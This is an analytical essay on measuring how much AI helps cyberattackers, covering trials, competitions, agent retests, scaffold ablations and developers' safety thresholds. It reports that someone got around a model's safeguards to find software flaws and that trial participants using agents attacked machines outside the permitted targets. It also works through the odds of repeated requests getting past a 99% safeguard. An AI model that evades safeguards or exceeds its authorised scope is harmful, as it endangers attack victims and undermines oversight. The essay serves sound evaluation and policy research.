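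Working code is not much use to someone who can't run it, so the researchers also tested 38 novices, who made 101 attempts at the eight tasks. Those with model-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). Both groups had internet access, which is a fairly good baseline because real novices can search for tutorials and ready-made tools.

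The evidence is encouraging but not strong. Calculating roughly from the interval, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 1 time in 40, which passes the usual threshold of 1 in 20, but not by much. A second analysis, which compared the groups task by task, found a 59% chance that a person with the code would do better than one without it, where 50% means no difference. The interval of 46% to 72% includes 50%, so the result was not significant. Che and colleagues suggest that eight tasks were too few for this analysis.

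The researchers also found that weaker performers closed 47% of the gap to the top performers. This seems to support the idea that AI helps novices most, but part of the improvement could be regression to the mean. People who do badly on one task have often been unlucky as well as unskilled, so they tend to do better on the next one even without help. The 47% figure would be stronger evidence if the researchers had ranked people with a separate test beforehand.

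Models rarely refused the individual steps in this benchmark, although half of the RAND participants who had AI were refused at least once. These findings are compatible because the first is a share of requests and the second is a share of people. If a model refuses only 0.7% of requests, someone who sends 100 has about an even chance of being refused at least once.

### Why timing only the finishers misleads

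Among participants who completed a challenge in the RAND trial, novices with AI were 2.2 times faster than novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times faster than those without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Random assignment makes the groups in a trial similar at the start, but the people who finish the task in each group may still differ. In a hypothetical example, six people have eight hours for a task, and AI makes each of them exactly twice as fast.

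| Person | Hours needed without AI | Hours needed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 3 |
| D | 10 (runs out of time) | 5 |
| E | 12 (runs out of time) | 6 |
| F | 14 (runs out of time) | 7 |
| **Average of those who finish** | **4** | **4** |

AI halved everyone's time, but it also let three slower people finish, so the averages are equal. A researcher who timed only the finishers would wrongly conclude that AI saved no time. The 2.2 figure may be too low for the same reason, because more novices finished RAND's easiest chain with AI than without it.

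The error can also make AI appear to save time when it helped nobody. This would happen if bad advice from a model made the slower participants give up, leaving only the fastest. With few finishers, one unusually quick or slow person can change the ratio a lot.

Researchers can avoid most of this by keeping the non-finishers in the data. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a trial of people repairing software flaws, gave participants 30 minutes per task and recorded a timeout if they submitted nothing, which shows that they needed more than 30 minutes. In the invented example, counting each failure as eight hours gives an average of six hours without AI and four with it. This understates the gain, because D, E and F would have needed more than eight hours, but it no longer hides the gain completely. Comparing the share of all participants who had finished by each hour would show the pattern without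 assigning times to the failures.

### NeuroGrid, where teams chose their own group

Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports a much larger comparison. The company runs hacking competitions and sells security training. In its NeuroGrid competition of November 2025, 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-assisted teams each attempted at least one of 36 challenges over 72 hours. People supervised the AI agents. Of the human-only teams, 441 (46%) solved at least one challenge, as did 87 of the AI-assisted teams (72.5%, though the company reports 73.3%).

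Hack The Box says the AI-assisted teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams. It calculated the ratio separately for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that hardly anyone solved. For example, if AI-assisted teams solve one challenge 40% of the time and another 2%, while human-only teams manage 20% and 0.2%, the ratios are 2 and 10, with an average of 6. But the AI-assisted teams have solved only about 2.1 times as many challenges per team. The company's other main figure, 27% against 16%, gives a ratio of 1.7 but covers only teams that had solved at least one challenge.

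Among the top 5% of teams, the average ratio fell to 1.69. This could mean that AI helps weaker teams more. It could also mean that the weakest human-only teams included many people who looked at one challenge and left, while teams that had made the effort to set up an agent were more committed.

The teams chose whether to use AI, which is the main difficulty in comparing them. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a later Hack The Box competition in which 17 of the top 25 teams had AI agents, but the designated agent accounts produced only 4.6% of all points awarded. The simplest explanation is that strong teams tend to adopt AI, although AI may also have helped some of them get into the top 25. If the same was true at NeuroGrid, some of the AI-assisted teams' advantage came from the people on them.

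The best human-only team at NeuroGrid solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32. This is weak evidence that top humans do better without AI, because there were 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-assisted ones, and the best team from a much larger group will usually win if the groups are otherwise equal.

The competition also shows how unstable finisher times can be. Hack The Box reports that, among all teams that solved a challenge, AI-assisted teams were 1.4 times as fast as human-only teams. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, they were "marginally slower on average". The results may differ because Hack The Box used medians, which a few very slow teams barely affect. Among the top 5% of teams, Hack The Box reports that AI-assisted teams were 4.1 times as fast. If that means the top 5% of each group, the figure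 is based on only six AI-assisted teams.

NeuroGrid is useful evidence that teams using agents could do well on professional-level challenges in 2025. To estimate uplift, I would trust the much smaller RAND trial more, because it assigned AI use at random.

### The June 2026 retest

Four of the researchers behind the RAND trial later gave the same challenges to AI agents (Sperisen et al.). They used Claude Code with two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their instructions and stepped in only to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

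For the harder chains, this is good evidence of new capability in the strict sense. Without an agent, novices and technical participants almost never succeeded in eight hours, even with a chatbot. Anyone who can run the agent can now apparently get the work done. The capability is new to those people, though not to everyone, and some participants might have succeeded without an agent if they had had months to learn.

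But the researchers did not randomly assign novices to use the agent in the retest, so nobody measured how many could install and supervise it. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that installation may still daunt some non-technical users, and add that a chatbot can help. I think they are probably right that many novices could manage, but this is a judgement, because the retest included no novices.

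The targets were also passive, so no defender could notice the agent and shut it out. The researchers call for tests with active defenders, partly because models are close to saturating CTFs. They saw one model save time and money by building on progress that a different model had left on a target. This is an interesting finding about half-repaired systems, but it means at least one of the quick results did not start from an untouched machine.

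### Better models or better tools?

The retest used newer models than the trial and ran them as agents that could carry out commands themselves, whereas participants in the trial had to question a chatbot and act on its answers. Because both things changed at once, the retest can't separate their effects.

Tang, Janis and colleagues studied 41 people who used an AI assistant in a 24-hour university competition (*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, 2026). They also ran autonomous agents on the same 17 new challenges. The table shows how many each agent solved with an older and a newer Claude model.

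| Agent software | With Claude Haiku 3.5 | With Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 1 | 3 |
| NYU Agent | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 11 |
| A proprietary agent | 3 | 12 |

The choice of software made little difference with the weaker model, but with the stronger one, the best software solved four times as many challenges as the worst. Newer models and better software seem to have made each other more effective, so there may be no single way to divide the improvement in the retest between them.

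The best agent came second when ranked against the human teams. Poor prompts and missing context often held back people using the assistant, even when the model could have solved the problem. This may help explain why RAND's participants gained so little from capable chatbots. An agent that writes its own instructions spares its user some of the prompting. But Tang and colleagues had no randomised group without AI, so they did not measure how much the assistant helped.

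People could still improve the best agent's result. Its developers went back to the five challenges it had failed, gave it occasional guidance and solved two more, which would have put it in first place. They were making a second attempt and knew the software well, so a novice might have added less. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) notes that the final answers in such competitions aren't enough to tell whether the model or the person steering it was responsible.

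### People working with agents

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that, unlike the retest, randomly assigned people to work with or without an agent. The task was penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The researchers paired 40 participants, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. Everyone then had eight hours to attack identical copies of a network.

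Matching makes it less likely that one group in a small trial happens to contain most of the experts. Even so, 20 pairs is a small sample. If we count only which member of each pair did better, the person with AI has to do better in at least 15 pairs to reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

The participants with AI produced more valid findings and reached more machines, and more of them found weaknesses in the internal part of the network. But the highest individual score went to someone without AI. The trial had no planted answer to retrieve, so experts checked each reported finding and scored it by severity, which guards against counting a model's false reports as successes.

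Yu and colleagues also ran the agent alone for the same length of time, and it failed to get into any internal machine. This suggests that, on this network at least, the people contributed something the agent lacked. Agents in the RAND retest needed almost no human help, but Yu and colleagues' trial used a different model and an open-ended task on a larger network, either of which could explain the difference.

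Because every participant had eight hours, the extra findings could reflect either speed or new capability. Testing outside the permitted targets also increased sharply in the group with AI. Criminals wouldn't be bound by those limits, but attacking extra machines gives defenders more chances to notice. The trial did not measure detection, so it can't show whether the broader attacks would have been easier to stop.

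### What trials can separate, and for how long

Trials are most useful for separating whether people complete a task from how long they take. If researchers record both for everyone, including the people who fail, they can tell whether AI lets more people finish or only helps the same people finish sooner. They can also compare novices with experts, provided they recruit enough of each. Existing trials are consistent with novices gaining more than experts, but none has firmly established this.

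Trials of people with and without AI are less informative about the other gains. A trial in which each participant attacks one network in a day provides little evidence of how many victims an attacker could handle at once, and a trial with passive targets can't test evasion. Measuring flexibility would also require a scripted attack as a baseline.

Estimates of uplift also go out of date quickly. RAND began its trial in September 2025 and published the results almost nine months later. If the length of task a model can complete doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, it would have grown nearly fourfold in that time. The retest measured AI as of April, so the trial's main result was already too low for the best public agents when RAND published it in May.

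Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* describes a similar change. The security company Forescout tested whether someone with limited experience could use AI to find and exploit flaws, and later repeated the test with agents instead of chatbots. Some public models could now do both without elaborate instructions, although false alarms were common and only a few models handled the harder tasks well. The retest is also dated. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported in December that two newer OpenAI models had beaten AISI's most difficult range.

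The results for people without AI should last longer, because unaided human skill changes slowly. Researchers can give the same challenges to each new model and compare its results with those of the original control group, as Sperisen and colleagues did for less than $20. Measuring how much a new model helps novices still requires recruiting novices for a trial, and RAND's trial took about five months.

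## Ways to isolate each gain, and the thresholds that use them

The retest of RAND's challenges used both newer models and better software, so it could not separate their effects. Researchers can separate them by removing or replacing one component and keeping everything else the same. This matters because governments and AI companies mostly restrict access to models, which achieves little if attackers get most of the benefit from other software that anyone can run.

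### What a very small model contributed

In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tested a system for finding software flaws with and without its handcrafted parts. The whole system runs on an ordinary laptop. Its language model has 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is tiny by current standards. The researchers tested the system on a program of about 550 lines in which they had planted nine weaknesses.

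| Set-up | Weaknesses found, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 9 |
| Without the handcrafted parts, counting correctly cited lines of code | 2 |
| Without the handcrafted parts, counting crashes | 0 |

Counting crashes is a stricter test than counting cited lines, because the model gets credit only if it produces an input that makes the program fail. Counting cited lines gives credit for pointing to the right place, which the model did twice, though it named the type of weakness correctly only once.

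Conventional analysis found almost all of the nine weaknesses, and the only one credited to the language model in the full system was also found by another part. The system might have found all nine without a language model, but researchers would have to run it that way to be sure. Someone who saw only the first row might wrongly conclude that a laptop-sized model can find every weakness in a program.

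The score of nine is a poor guide to how the system would do on other programs, because the researchers had revised the system over five versions against the same nine weaknesses. An early version scored a false 100% by reading the answers in the program's comments. Riegler and colleagues accept this limitation and rely instead on the gap between the set-ups, which they say the revisions did not create. Their argument is only partly convincing, because the revisions raised the full system's score but couldn't help the model on its own, so the gap might be smaller on an unfamiliar program.

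Riegler and colleagues also tested only one small model, so their study can't show what a large one would contribute, and they don't claim that systems matter more than models. A leading model might find all nine weaknesses without the handcrafted parts.

Other evidence suggests that the surrounding software, or scaffold, still matters when the model is strong. Riegler and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues in which the same model's success rate on 89 command-line tasks ranged from about 20% to 80%, depending on the scaffold. In the university competition described earlier, though, even the best scaffold could not make up for a weak model, while the handcrafted parts in Riegler's experiment depended little on the model.

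### A comparison of four set-ups

A fuller experiment would give the same targets, time and human help to four set-ups:

- a script alone
- a strong model alone, with only a basic way to run commands
- a scaffold with a weak model
- the same scaffold with the strong model

Different pairs of set-ups measure different gains. In the table, "full system" means the scaffold with the strong model.

| Comparison | Quantity to measure | What the difference shows |
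|---|---|---|
| Full system and script, on familiar targets | Time per task and targets per operator-hour | Speed and scale |
| Full system and script, on targets for which nobody wrote the script | Success rate | Operational flexibility |
| Full system and script, with the same actions on the target | Detection rate | Evasion gain |
| Full system and scaffold with the weak model | Success rate | Contribution of the stronger model |
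| Full system and strong model alone | Success rate | Contribution of the scaffold |
| Full system and skilled people with the best non-AI tools and ample time | Success rate on tasks where the people almost always fail | Capability new to everyone |

The last row needs a fifth group, made up of those skilled people. Researchers would need a randomised trial to find out whether a capability is new to a particular kind of attacker.

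The contributions of the model and the scaffold do not simply add up. Suppose the set-ups have these success rates on unfamiliar targets:

| Set-up | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Script alone | 10% |
| Strong model alone | 20% |
| Scaffold with weak model | 25% |
| Scaffold with strong model | 60% |

The full system beats the script by 50 percentage points. The stronger model seems to contribute 35 of them (60 − 25) and the scaffold 40 (60 − 20). These add up to 75, which is too high partly because the calculation double-counts successes that require both a strong model and a good scaffold.

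Testing the weak model alone would reveal the overlap. If it succeeds 5% of the time, switching to the strong model adds 15 points without the scaffold and 35 points with it. The 20-point difference depends on having both, and there is no single correct way to divide it between the model and the scaffold.

The most useful figure depends on what attackers already have. If a good scaffold is free to download, releasing the strong model adds 35 points, and a government deciding whether to restrict the model needs this figure. If attackers already have the strong model, publishing the scaffold adds 40 points, which is the figure a researcher needs when deciding whether to publish it.

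Researchers should also develop the scaffold on one set of targets and test it on another, to avoid the problem with Riegler's nine weaknesses. They should report how long the scaffold took to build. Riegler and colleagues say their system required months of design work and specialist knowledge. A scaffold that takes 500 hours to build adds 100 hours of work per victim if the attacker has five victims, but only six minutes if there are 5,000.

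### Finding the stages that limit attackers

A gain can be large and clearly due to AI but still make little difference to an attacker, because it speeds up something that was already cheap. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore start by asking which stages of an attack hold attackers back. Their method has four steps:

1. **Choose typical attacks.** The researchers studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of real breaches, and selected seven kinds of attack. These include phishing, malware and attacks that use zero-days. They compare this selection to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation.
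2. **Find the bottlenecks.** They divide each attack into stages, from researching the victim to the final theft or damage, and look for the stages that cost attackers the most time, money or skill. They used timelines of past breaches and asked experts to estimate the relative costs.
3. **Test models on those stages.** The tests should show how far AI reduces the cost of each bottleneck.
4. **Combine the results.** This gives each model a "cost differential score", which is higher if the model could do more to make attacks cheaper.

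To see why the bottleneck matters, suppose an attacker needs 80 hours to find a flaw that works on every victim. Each victim then takes another 20 hours: 5 to research, 10 to move through the network and 5 to sort the stolen data.

| | Total for 1 victim | Total for 100 victims |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 hours | 2,080 hours |
| AI sorts data ten times faster | 95.5 hours (4.5% less) | 1,630 hours (22% less) |
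| AI finds the flaw twice as fast | 60 hours (40% less) | 2,040 hours (2% less) |

For an attacker with one victim, sorting data ten times faster barely helps. Even if sorting took no time, the attack would be only 5 hours shorter out of 100, whereas doubling the speed of the longest stage would save 40 hours.

The result reverses with 100 victims because the attacker finds the flaw once but sorts data 100 times. Sorting, which took little work for one victim, now accounts for almost a quarter of the total. A spy with one important target and a criminal with hundreds of ordinary ones can therefore have different bottlenecks, even if they use the same techniques. Any estimate of the work an attack takes needs to include the assumed number of victims.

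Bottlenecks also change. If AI cut the search for a flaw from 80 hours to 8, an attack on one victim would take 28 hours, and moving through the network would become the longest stage. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore plan to keep updating their selection of attacks and their analysis of bottlenecks.

Although the method is meant to measure costs, their published results are success rates rather than hours or money saved. In early 2025 they tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges. It did best at avoiding detection and related tasks (40%) and worst at exploiting flaws (6.25%). The researchers concluded that AI at the time mainly increased attackers' speed and scale. These scores are now far out of date. To convert them into savings, researchers would also need to know how long each attempt takes, how much checking it needs and what a failure costs. The paper acknowledges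 that its estimates of what each stage costs without AI are also partly subjective.

A cost measure works well for speed and scale. It can also cover some capabilities that are new to the attacker, because a novice who can't write an exploit may be able to hire an expert. If the expert charges $20,000 and a model does the same job for $200, the cost falls by 99%. But a capability that is new to everyone has no earlier price, so researchers have to measure it by success rate instead.

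### What triggers the developers' thresholds

Large AI developers publish safety policies that describe how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for these developers, has compared its members' cyber thresholds. The rows below for Anthropic, Google and Amazon use the wording from that comparison, though the companies may have revised their thresholds since. The rows for OpenAI come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

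| Threshold | What triggers it | Gains it covers | Baseline it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removing bottlenecks to larger operations, by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Mainly speed and scale | Existing bottlenecks |
| OpenAI, Critical | Developing zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or planning and carrying out novel attacks from a general goal | New capability for most attackers, possibly for everyone | None |
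| Anthropic | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | Any gain, including evasion | None |
| Google | Enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | Any gain | Implied: the harm expected without the model |
| Amazon | Material uplift that lets a moderately skilled person find new, high-value flaws and automate their exploitation | New capability for that person, with some automation | Publicly available research and tools |

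OpenAI's two levels, High and Critical, come closest to separating scale from new capability. A High model can greatly increase the volume of existing attacks, and OpenAI requires strong safeguards before releasing one. A Critical model can create a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI requires safeguards during its development as well.

In practice, the line between the levels is less clear. In December 2025 OpenAI described High models as able to develop zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. That description is closer to new capability and evasion than the framework's wording, which is about scaling. A model that only made familiar attacks ten times cheaper might be High under the framework but not under the December description.

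A Critical model also need not do anything that human experts can't do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designates Astra as the company's first Critical model, partly because of the browser and operating system attacks described earlier. Skilled people can develop such attacks too, given enough time. The announcement compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the threshold doesn't require a comparison with experts. The designation is therefore good evidence that Astra can automate rare skills, but it doesn't establish a capability that is new to everyone. OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger protections (*Safety overview*, 2026).

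These levels may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August. OpenAI still applied the 2025 conditions to Astra in September.

Google's threshold is the broadest because it is based on expected harm, which any gain could increase. Google DeepMind (2025) said its safety framework recognises that AI could automate and accelerate attacks and lower their cost, so the company evidently has more than new capability in mind. But the threshold is hard to test, because Google would have to estimate how many attackers would use the model, whom they would attack and how much damage they would do.

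### Fixed and moving baselines

The baselines differ as much as the triggers. OpenAI tracks a type of risk only if the harm is "net new", meaning that it could not be caused with existing tools "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". The framework suggests using the tools available in 2021 as the baseline. A familiar attack can therefore count as net new if AI makes it much larger or cheaper. However, OpenAI uses this test to choose which risks to track, not to judge whether a particular model has reached a threshold. Its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons explicitly compares a model's help with that of 2021 tools, but its cyber thresholds do not.

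Amazon's baseline of public research and tools moves as other companies release better models. Suppose 5% of moderately skilled people can carry out a certain attack without AI, and five successive public releases each add 6 percentage points. Each release adds only 6 points over the best public model before it, which a developer might consider immaterial, but the fifth adds 30 points over the tools of 2021.

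A moving baseline like Amazon's shows what withholding one model would achieve, given that attackers can use the others. But small gains from successive models can add up to a large gain for attackers without any model reaching the threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's December 2025 review, warns that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the industry.

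A dispute in June 2026 depended on the choice of baseline. The US government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, reportedly after someone got around their safeguards to find software flaws. According to Riegler and colleagues, Anthropic replied that the flaws seemed simple and that other public models could find them too. The government lifted the restriction within three weeks, after its researchers tested the safeguards. The two sides had no agreed way to measure how much the models added.

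Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for such cases. A finding scores zero if a public tool can produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time, with an equivalent scaffold and no extra expert help. This keeps time, scaffold and expertise the same, much as the component comparison does. But the baseline changes as public tools improve, so the same finding could score lower a year later.

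### How much uplift is "material"?

SaferAI reviewed 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, and Amazon's "material uplift" also lacks one.

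The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, largely agrees, which makes the criticism more persuasive. The Forum says that terms such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material" leave developers to judge how much uplift is acceptable, and that this may make companies harder to compare. SaferAI accepts, however, that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

In Amazon's 2025 evaluation of Nova Premier, Krishna and colleagues found that the model scored higher on security knowledge than its predecessor, Nova Pro, but did no better at solving hacking challenges. Amazon's security teams also tried to use the model to develop malware and find zero-days, and reported that its safeguards worked well. Neither test compared a moderately skilled person using the model with a similar person using public tools, which is the comparison in Amazon's own threshold.

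Amazon could make the threshold measurable by specifying a group of people, a task, a time limit and a minimum gain. For example, uplift might be material if the share of moderately skilled people who can find and exploit a new flaw within a month rises from 2% to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need roughly 140 people in each group. That is nearly twice as many people as took part in RAND's whole trial, and each would have to work for a month.

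Thresholds based on outcomes are easier to test. According to the Frontier Model Forum's comparison, one of Meta's thresholds is the automated takeover of a company-sized network protected to best-practice standards, including full patching and multi-factor authentication. An evaluator can build such a network and see whether a model can take it over. The test needs no novices and no definition of "material", though the evaluator still has to decide what counts as best practice. Like other tests without human participants, it measures capability rather than uplift.

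Any such test sets only a lower limit on what a model can do. Riegler and colleagues point out that a developer's result depends on its prompts, scaffold and budget, and that somebody else may do better with the same model. In the invented comparison above, a developer who tested the strong model alone would report a success rate of 20%, while an attacker with a good scaffold would succeed 60% of the time. A developer should therefore report the test conditions with the score, and leave a margin below the threshold. The margin matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can't withdraw one after someone builds a better scaffold.

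### Should new capability come first?

New capability is arguably the more serious gain, because organisations protect themselves against the attacks they know, and a new capability can breach targets that withstood every earlier attack. OpenAI explains its Critical level by saying that novel operations generally pose the greatest threat because they are unpredictable and scarce. According to the Frontier Model Forum, nearly every member company treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major marker.

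New capability is also harder to contain with imperfect safeguards. Suppose a model's safeguards stop 99% of harmful requests. A criminal who needs help with thousands of routine steps will find the model almost useless, but an attacker who needs one working exploit can keep trying. With 300 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The company running the model can reduce that chance by closing the account after a few attempts, but a single request that gets through may still be enough for the attacker.

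Speed and scale alone can still cause severe harm. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year against poorly defended organisations, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The annual loss is $200 million. If AI lets the criminals make ten times as many attempts with the same success rate, the annual loss rises to $2 billion, even though every attack is of a familiar kind.

Suppose instead that a new capability lets attackers into ten organisations that had previously kept them out. It would do as much additional damage only if those organisations lost an average of $180 million each. A bank or a power company could lose that much, but most businesses are unlikely to. The comparison therefore depends heavily on which organisations the capability lets attackers into.

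The example probably understates the harm from scale, because it assumes that the damage per attack stays the same as attacks increase. In October 2026, some companies that investigate breaches were already turning victims away. A victim who has to wait for help may lose more data or stay closed for longer, so ten times as many attacks could do more than ten times the damage.

Familiar attacks are still a threat because many organisations don't use the known defences against them. Verizon found that organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws known to be under attack, which suggests that many easy targets remain. OpenAI's High threshold reflects this concern, since the company warns that scaling up existing attacks could upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

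Focusing on new capability can also lead developers to concentrate on the wrong attackers. The Frontier Model Forum notes that most thresholds concern help for people with little skill and do little to cover skilled, well-funded groups, which may be able to do the most harm. These groups already have most of the capabilities they need, so they might gain mainly speed and scale. The Forum also leaves open how to count small gains spread over many novices, none of whom becomes very dangerous alone.

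A developer can set thresholds for more than one gain. OpenAI ranks Critical above High but requires safeguards at both levels, so a model that only automates familiar attacks can still require them. Amazon's cyber threshold, as the Forum records it, has no equivalent of the High level. A model could let professional criminals carry out a hundred times as many familiar attacks and still fall below the threshold, provided it didn't help moderately skilled people find new flaws.
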